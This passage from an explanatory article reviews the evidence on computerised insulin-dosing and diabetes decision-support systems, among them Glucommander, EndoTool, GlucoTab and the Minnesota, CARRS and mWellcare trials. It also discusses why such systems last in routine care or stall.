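These are all cheap, basic tests, and a clinical trial would have been a poor substitute for them. A fault that needs an unusual phone setting may never appear among 80 participants, and a trial can't test an update that doesn't exist yet. This supports FDA's emphasis on software and human-factors testing, but the value of that testing depends heavily on what the testers think to try. Roche had publicly reported its region fault eight years before Insulet's. The magnifier fault should have been foreseeable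 too, since diabetes can damage the eyes and some users will need to enlarge the text.

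## Which systems have lasted in routine care, and did care improve?

Software that sets the rate of an insulin drip probably has the longest record in routine care. Intravenous insulin acts within minutes, so the next glucose reading shows whether the last rate was right, and a nurse is there to correct a mistake.

### A formula for the insulin drip

Glucommander is one of the older programs of this kind. Newton, Smiley and colleagues (2010), in *A Comparison Study of Continuous Insulin Infusion Protocols*, give its formula:

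units per hour = (glucose − 60) × multiplier

The multiplier starts at 0.02. At a glucose of 260 mg/dL, the program recommends (260 − 60) × 0.02 = 4 units an hour. At 160 it recommends 2 units, and at 60 it recommends none.

A fixed multiplier would not suit everyone. Suppose a patient needs 2 units of insulin an hour to keep glucose steady. With a multiplier of 0.02, glucose would settle at 160, since (160 − 60) × 0.02 is 2. To hold the same patient at 100, the program has to raise the multiplier to 0.05, since (100 − 60) × 0.05 is also 2. It makes these adjustments as readings come in. It also sets the time of the nurse's next check, between 20 minutes and two hours later, and schedules checks earlier if glucose is falling faster than expected.

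*Glucommander* (2005), a paper by a group that had used the program extensively, covers 5,080 courses of intravenous insulin totaling about 120,000 hours. Average glucose fell below 150 mg/dL within three hours. In 2.6% of the courses, or about 130, glucose dropped below 40 mg/dL. The paper calls none of these lows severe, although later hospital studies count any reading below 40 as severe. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether nurses using a paper chart would have done worse.

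Newton and colleagues made that comparison in 153 intensive-care patients at four American hospitals, randomly assigning each to Glucommander or a paper protocol. Nurses using the paper protocol looked up the insulin rate in a column and moved to a column with higher rates if glucose fell too slowly. The glucose target was 80 to 120 mg/dL in both groups.

| | Glucommander | Paper protocol |
|---|---|---|
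| Time to reach the target | 4.8 hours | 7.8 hours |
| Readings in the target range afterwards | 71% | 51% |
| Patients with a reading below 60 mg/dL | 42.9% | 31.9% |
| Patients with a reading below 40 mg/dL | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Died in hospital | 26.0% | 21.9% |

The program clearly hit the target more often. The differences in the last three rows could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial increase in lows. The data are compatible with the share of patients below 60 mg/dL being anywhere from 4 percentage points lower with the program to 26 points higher. The paper group's percentages leave out four patients whose glucose stayed above 180 on the strongest column and whom the researchers moved to Glucommander. Counting them would probably have made the paper protocol look worse on high glucose.

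A much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, had by then found more deaths among intensive-care patients whose doctors aimed for near-normal glucose. Guidelines moved to 140 to 180 mg/dL for most of these patients and stopped recommending targets below 110. Much of Glucommander's advantage in its own trial was therefore in reaching glucose levels that doctors no longer aim for. Three of that trial's researchers had a financial stake, two through stock in a company called Glucotec and one through part-ownership of Glucommander.

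Even a good dosing formula needs timely glucose readings. *Computerized intensive insulin dosing can mitigate hypoglycemia and achieve tight glycemic control* reviewed 4,588 intensive-care patients treated with a similar program, GlucoStabilizer, in 2006 and 2007. The patients had 254 episodes of glucose below 40 mg/dL, and the most common contributing cause was a late glucose check, which occurred in 170 episodes (67%). Testing the program's calculations would not reveal this problem. If a nurse is due to check at 2 p.m. but is busy until 3, the pump keeps running at a rate set for the patient's glucose at 1.

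Glucommander is still on sale. Glytec's *Revolutionizing glycemic management in hospitals* describes a cloud-based version that connects to hospital records and also covers injected insulin.

### EndoTool's 98 per cent

Its competitor EndoTool first got FDA clearance in 2006, according to Medical Device Network. Glooko bought EndoTool's maker in September 2025. The FDA cleared a cloud version on 1 May 2026, 43 days after receiving the application.

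The largest set of routine data on EndoTool comes from one American health system. Aloi and Chidester (2026), in *Virtual Elimination of Severe Hypoglycemia Utilizing a Computerized Insulin Dosing Algorithm*, counted every glucose reading from 17,838 patients on EndoTool at 19 hospitals between 2023 and 2025. Of 362,901 readings, 18 were below 40 mg/dL, or 0.005%. Under the hospitals' earlier paper protocol, the share was 0.23%, a rate that would have produced about 835 such readings. (Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine's *Computerized intravenous insulin algorithm virtually eliminates severe hypoglycemia across 19 hospitals* (2026) gives 16 readings, but 18 fits the published percentage better.)

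Aloi told the journal that paper protocols mainly follow how fast glucose is changing, while EndoTool also estimates how much insulin is still active in the patient's body. This difference is a plausible reason for an improvement.

The size of the drop is harder to trust. The poster does not give the size or dates of the paper group, or how ill its patients were. Intensive-care targets have loosened over the years, which alone would prevent many lows. Counting readings instead of patients also distorts the comparison. A nurse who finds a reading of 38 will usually repeat it, so one episode can count more than once, and a protocol that asks for more checks reduces the share of readings that are low. These effects could explain part of the 46-fold difference, but probably not all of it.

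A second comparison, *Computer versus paper insulin protocol for managing hyperglycemia in three ICUs*, found a much smaller benefit. One of 179 EndoTool patients (0.56%) had a reading below 40 mg/dL, against four of 580 on paper (0.69%). EndoTool patients had lower median glucose (141.5 mg/dL against 159.9), but their rate of readings below 70, adjusted for time on the protocol, was 65% higher. Software has less to improve when the paper protocol is already good, and the old protocol at the 19 hospitals may have been a poor one.

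Two of the poster's other claims need caution. It credits EndoTool with preventing 2,213 lows because the program predicted a fall below 70 mg/dL and recommended carbohydrate, but nobody knows how many of those patients would have gone low without it. The poster also says that patients with very poor kidney function, who clear insulin slowly, were about as safe as patients with healthy kidneys. That claim is based on one severe reading among 677 patients. With only one event, the true rate could be more than five times as high as the observed rate, or about eight times the rate in patients with healthy kidneys. Chidester is EndoTool's medical director at Glooko.

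The results also come from the older version. The FDA's summary of the cloud version lists changes to "dosing calculations and targeting" and says that the new logic takes nutrition into account. It also says that the core dosing algorithm is unchanged and gives that as a reason for not requiring a clinical study. Glooko (2026) agrees that the algorithm is the same. Both statements can be true if the changes are outside the core algorithm, but outsiders can't tell how often the two versions would recommend different doses. Hospitals that switch could find out by running both versions on the same past records.

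### Injections on the ward

GlucoTab, from Graz in Austria, is for patients who are not critically ill, who usually get insulin by injection and whose feedback is slower. It calculates a starting daily dose from the patient's age, weight and kidney function and splits it equally between basal and mealtime insulin. A doctor confirms the total each day, and GlucoTab suggests a dose to nurses after each of four daily fingersticks.

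Aberer and colleagues tested the program in 30 patients, aged 74 on average, with a long-acting insulin it had not handled before. Doctors followed 94.2% of the suggested daily doses. Nurses accepted 99.5% of the basal doses and 85.0% of the mealtime doses, and when staff changed a dose, they typically reduced it by about 2 units. Of 722 fingerstick readings, 52.2% were between 70 and 140 mg/dL, the range the researchers chose, and 74.8% were between 70 and 180.

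The 52.2% figure looks worse than it is, because guidelines recommend 140 to 180 mg/dL for most hospital patients, so a reading of 150 met the guideline but missed the study's range. The researchers compared it with 42% in an earlier trial at other hospitals, which is a weak comparison because the patients, meals and staff all differed. Average glucose fell from 214 mg/dL before the study to 135 after six days, but only 14 patients were still in the study by then, and glucose often falls anyway as an acute illness passes.

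Of the fingerstick readings, 1.25% were below 70 mg/dL, compared with 7.1% of readings from glucose sensors, which the staff could not see. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two. The sensors were a type that tends to read low, and in an earlier comparison they found about four times as many lows as fingersticks did. But the routine fingersticks stopped at bedtime, so they would miss overnight lows.

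The setting favoured the software. The ward specialised in diabetes, its nurses already knew GlucoTab, and two of the researchers work for the company that makes it. The researchers expect that acceptance might be lower on wards where diabetes is not the main concern, although they cite an earlier study in which a surgical ward did well with it. *Space GlucoseControl system for blood glucose control in intensive care patients*, a study of another program in ordinary European intensive-care units, warns that feasibility studies often give more optimistic results than routine use. Routine use in that study still gave good results, with glucose in the target range 83% of the time.

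A hospital can also build the calculator into its own records system. UCSF's *Algorithm Improves Blood Sugar Control in Hospitalized Patients* (2024) reports on three years of use at three San Francisco hospitals, in thousands of patients who were fasting or being fed by tube or vein. Patients whose doses came from the calculator had fewer severe blood sugar highs and lows and shorter stays than patients dosed conventionally. The patients were not randomly assigned, so those dosed by the calculator may have been easier to treat.

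### Was it the software or the staff?

In primary care, decision support mostly advises on which drug to add and when. Its effect on HbA1c takes months to appear, and by then other things in the clinic have changed too, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is due to the software.

The most convincing early success came from Minnesota, where O'Connor, Sperl-Hillen and colleagues first examined why earlier tools, including several of their own, had failed (*Impact of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Diabetes Care*, 2011). Most of the tools gave general reminders without naming a drug. The advice often appeared late in the visit, when doctors skipped it. Clinics had not changed anyone's duties to make room for the tools or rewarded doctors for the extra work.

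Their program, Diabetes Wizard, was meant to avoid all four problems. A nurse opened it with one click, printed a page and put it on the examination room door, so the doctor read it before going in. In a made-up example of a 68-year-old man with an HbA1c of 8.4% who took only glipizide, the page suggested starting metformin and gave the dose and the steps for raising it. After the visit, the doctor filled in a short form saying whether treatment had changed. The form was quickest to complete if the doctor had strengthened the treatment.

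The researchers randomly assigned 11 clinics with 2,556 patients to use the program or continue usual care. Among patients whose HbA1c was above the 7% goal, it fell by 0.26 percentage points more in the clinics with the program (interval 0.06 to 0.47), which corresponds to an average glucose about 7 mg/dL lower. Blood pressure control improved a little, but cholesterol did not. Doctors used the program at 62.6% of visits.

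Each doctor also received $800 at the start and another $800 for completing the forms at 70% or more of diabetes visits, and the nurses at each clinic shared $500. The trial can't separate the program's effect from the effects of the payments or the new routine. About two thirds of eligible doctors joined in the clinics with the program and half in the others, and the program group may have attracted more motivated doctors. Moderate use continued for more than a year after the payments stopped, so money was not the only reason doctors used the program.

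CARRS, a trial of 1,146 patients at ten clinics in India and Pakistan, combined software with care coordinators who were not doctors. The patients had an average HbA1c of 9.9%. According to *Rationale and protocol for estimating the economic value*, the coordinators entered all the data into the software, passed its prompts to the doctor and helped patients keep to their treatment. Doctors could reject a prompt but had to give a reason. According to *Predicting control of cardiovascular disease risk factors in South Asia*, the programme ran for 30 months, and its goal was an HbA1c below 7% together with controlled blood pressure or cholesterol. In 2016 the researchers reported that 18% of patients in the programme had met the goal, against 8% under usual care, and that HbA1c had fallen by about half a point more in the programme group.

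The mWellcare trial came closer to isolating the software's effect. Prabhakaran, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of an mHealth-Based Electronic Decision Support System for Integrated Management*, enrolled 3,698 people with diabetes or high blood pressure at 40 rural health centres in India. Every centre had a nurse for chronic diseases, and its doctors got training in the guidelines. At half the centres, the nurse also entered each patient's details into a tablet, which produced a treatment plan for the doctor to accept or change, and patients got text message reminders.

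After a year, HbA1c had fallen by 0.48 points with the software and by 0.58 points without it. The difference of 0.11 points favoured the centres without the software, with an interval from 0.24 points better with the software to 0.45 points worse.

| Trial | What the software group also had | What the comparison group had | Extra fall in HbA1c with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | New clinic routine, payments | Usual care | 0.26 points |
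| CARRS | Care coordinators | Usual care | About 0.5 points |
| mWellcare | Nurses, training, text reminders | Nurses, training | None |

The simplest explanation is that staff produced much of the benefit, because it disappeared when the comparison group also had nurses and training. Prabhakaran and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and point to the value of nurses and access to medicines. A software recommendation for a second drug does little for a patient whose clinic has run out of it.

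Neither mWellcare group had ordinary care, so part of the fall of about half a point in both may have happened because people joined when their glucose was unusually high. The trials also differed in country, patients and software, which limits the comparison. mWellcare doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it makes one as large as the benefit in Minnesota unlikely in those health centres.

In a Belgian trial, *Computerized clinical decision support system for diabetes in primary care*, Heselmans, Delvaux and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned groups of practices to a guideline-based program and also found no improvement in the quality of care. In India, some of the mWellcare researchers have since described adding decision support to the national programme while moving some of the doctors' tasks to other staff (Jindal, Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Improving care for hypertension and diabetes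 in India*).

Only the Minnesota program clearly continued after its trial. *Primary Care Provider Use Rates of a Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2017) describes a version modified for adults at high risk of heart disease, which kept the diabetes advice. Sperl-Hillen, Rossom and colleagues report in *Priorities Wizard* (2019) that the same group had a web-based successor at several health systems by then.

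### What researchers test, and for how long

Most studies are too short to show whether a system will last. Of the 75 studies in the review by Huang and colleagues that gave a follow-up period, only seven ran for more than two years. CARRS is unusual because *Effect of a multicomponent quality improvement strategy* (Ali, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports on its patients after 6.5 years, long enough to look at complications as well as glucose.

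Huang and colleagues conclude that decision support is effective and safe, because 45 of the 63 studies that measured glucose (71%) found a significant improvement. That count weights a study of 30 people the same as one of 3,000. It is also weak evidence that the systems caused the improvement, since 22 of the 85 studies in the review had no comparison group. Studies that found no benefit are less likely to be published. The true share of useful systems is probably lower than 71%.

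The October 2026 review by Rodrigues and colleagues includes only randomised trials, so every study has a comparison. But three of its seven trials tested pumps that deliver insulin automatically.

| System | Who or what acts on the dose | Time each person spent on it |
|---|---|---|
| iNCDSS | Hospital doctor | 5 days |
| Stanford voice assistant | Patient | 8 weeks |
| ABC4D | Patient | 12 weeks |
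| PEPPER | Patient | 12 weeks |
| AIDANET | Pump | 1 week |
| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | Pump | 20 hours |
| Exercise-aware pump controller | Pump | About 3 days |

AIDANET's trial had six participants, and the neural-network pump ran for a single session in a hotel. Only the systems in the first four rows give advice that a person can refuse, and none of their trials lasted longer than 12 weeks.

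The review by Rodrigues and colleagues leaves out both ADVICE4U and the McGill trial, which seem to meet its criteria. The McGill trial is the main evidence against their claim that decision support has not significantly improved glucose control in type 1 diabetes. Including ADVICE4U would have raised the length of the longest trial from 12 weeks to six months. Adding both would not change their more general conclusion that the trials are too few, small and short to settle how well these systems work.

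### Why prototypes stop

Systems often stall because somebody has to enter the data. DIASnet's users had trouble with this, and Rodrigues and colleagues see the need for clinicians to review stored meals as an obstacle to wider use of PEPPER. The systems that did better reduced this work or hired people to do it. In Graz, the meter sent its readings to GlucoTab through the hospital's laboratory system. In Minnesota, a nurse had to click only once, and CARRS employed people to enter the data.

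O'Connor's team had examined failed tools and found that advice is easy to ignore when it arrives at the wrong moment. *Current Status and Future Prospects for Electronic Point-of-Care Clinical Decision Support* (O'Connor, Desai and colleagues, 2013), a later review by some of the same researchers, adds that early reminders got doctors to order more tests but did not lower patients' glucose. Clinic staff could therefore use a system, and change what they did because of it, without any benefit to patients.

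Keeping a system up to date takes more work than it seems to. POIRO fell behind new insulins, and drug advisers can fall behind new guidelines. GlucoTab's makers had tested the system and gained approval for its use with two versions of one long-acting insulin, but adding a different one took a new study in Graz with 30 patients. The ethics committee approved that study in October 2018, and the results appeared in May 2026. Such a delay is manageable for a company with a product to sell but usually not for a doctoral student.

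Funding often ends with the trial, as POIRO's developers found when they wanted to run a larger trial. The mWellcare trial paid for the nurses at 30 of its 40 centres. If that money stopped, those centres would lose the nurse who operated the tablet, and the software would go unused even if its advice were good. Adding decision support to a national programme, as the Indian researchers later proposed, is one way to avoid this.

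Systems also depend on companies that can close or change direction. PEPPER's trial ended early because the maker of its pump left the market, and a dosing program that works only with a discontinued pump cannot last in routine care. EndoTool's new owner, Glooko, kept it on sale, but hospitals that run it on their own computers now face a move to the cloud version. Glooko has promised them continued support, training and help with the move.

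Liability is the hardest of these reasons to document. The FDA's summary for EndoTool says the health professional must make the final dose decision and not rely on the software alone. A hospital that buys the program therefore keeps most of the responsibility for the doses. That may well deter some hospitals, but there seems to be no published case of a diabetes system shutting down because of liability.
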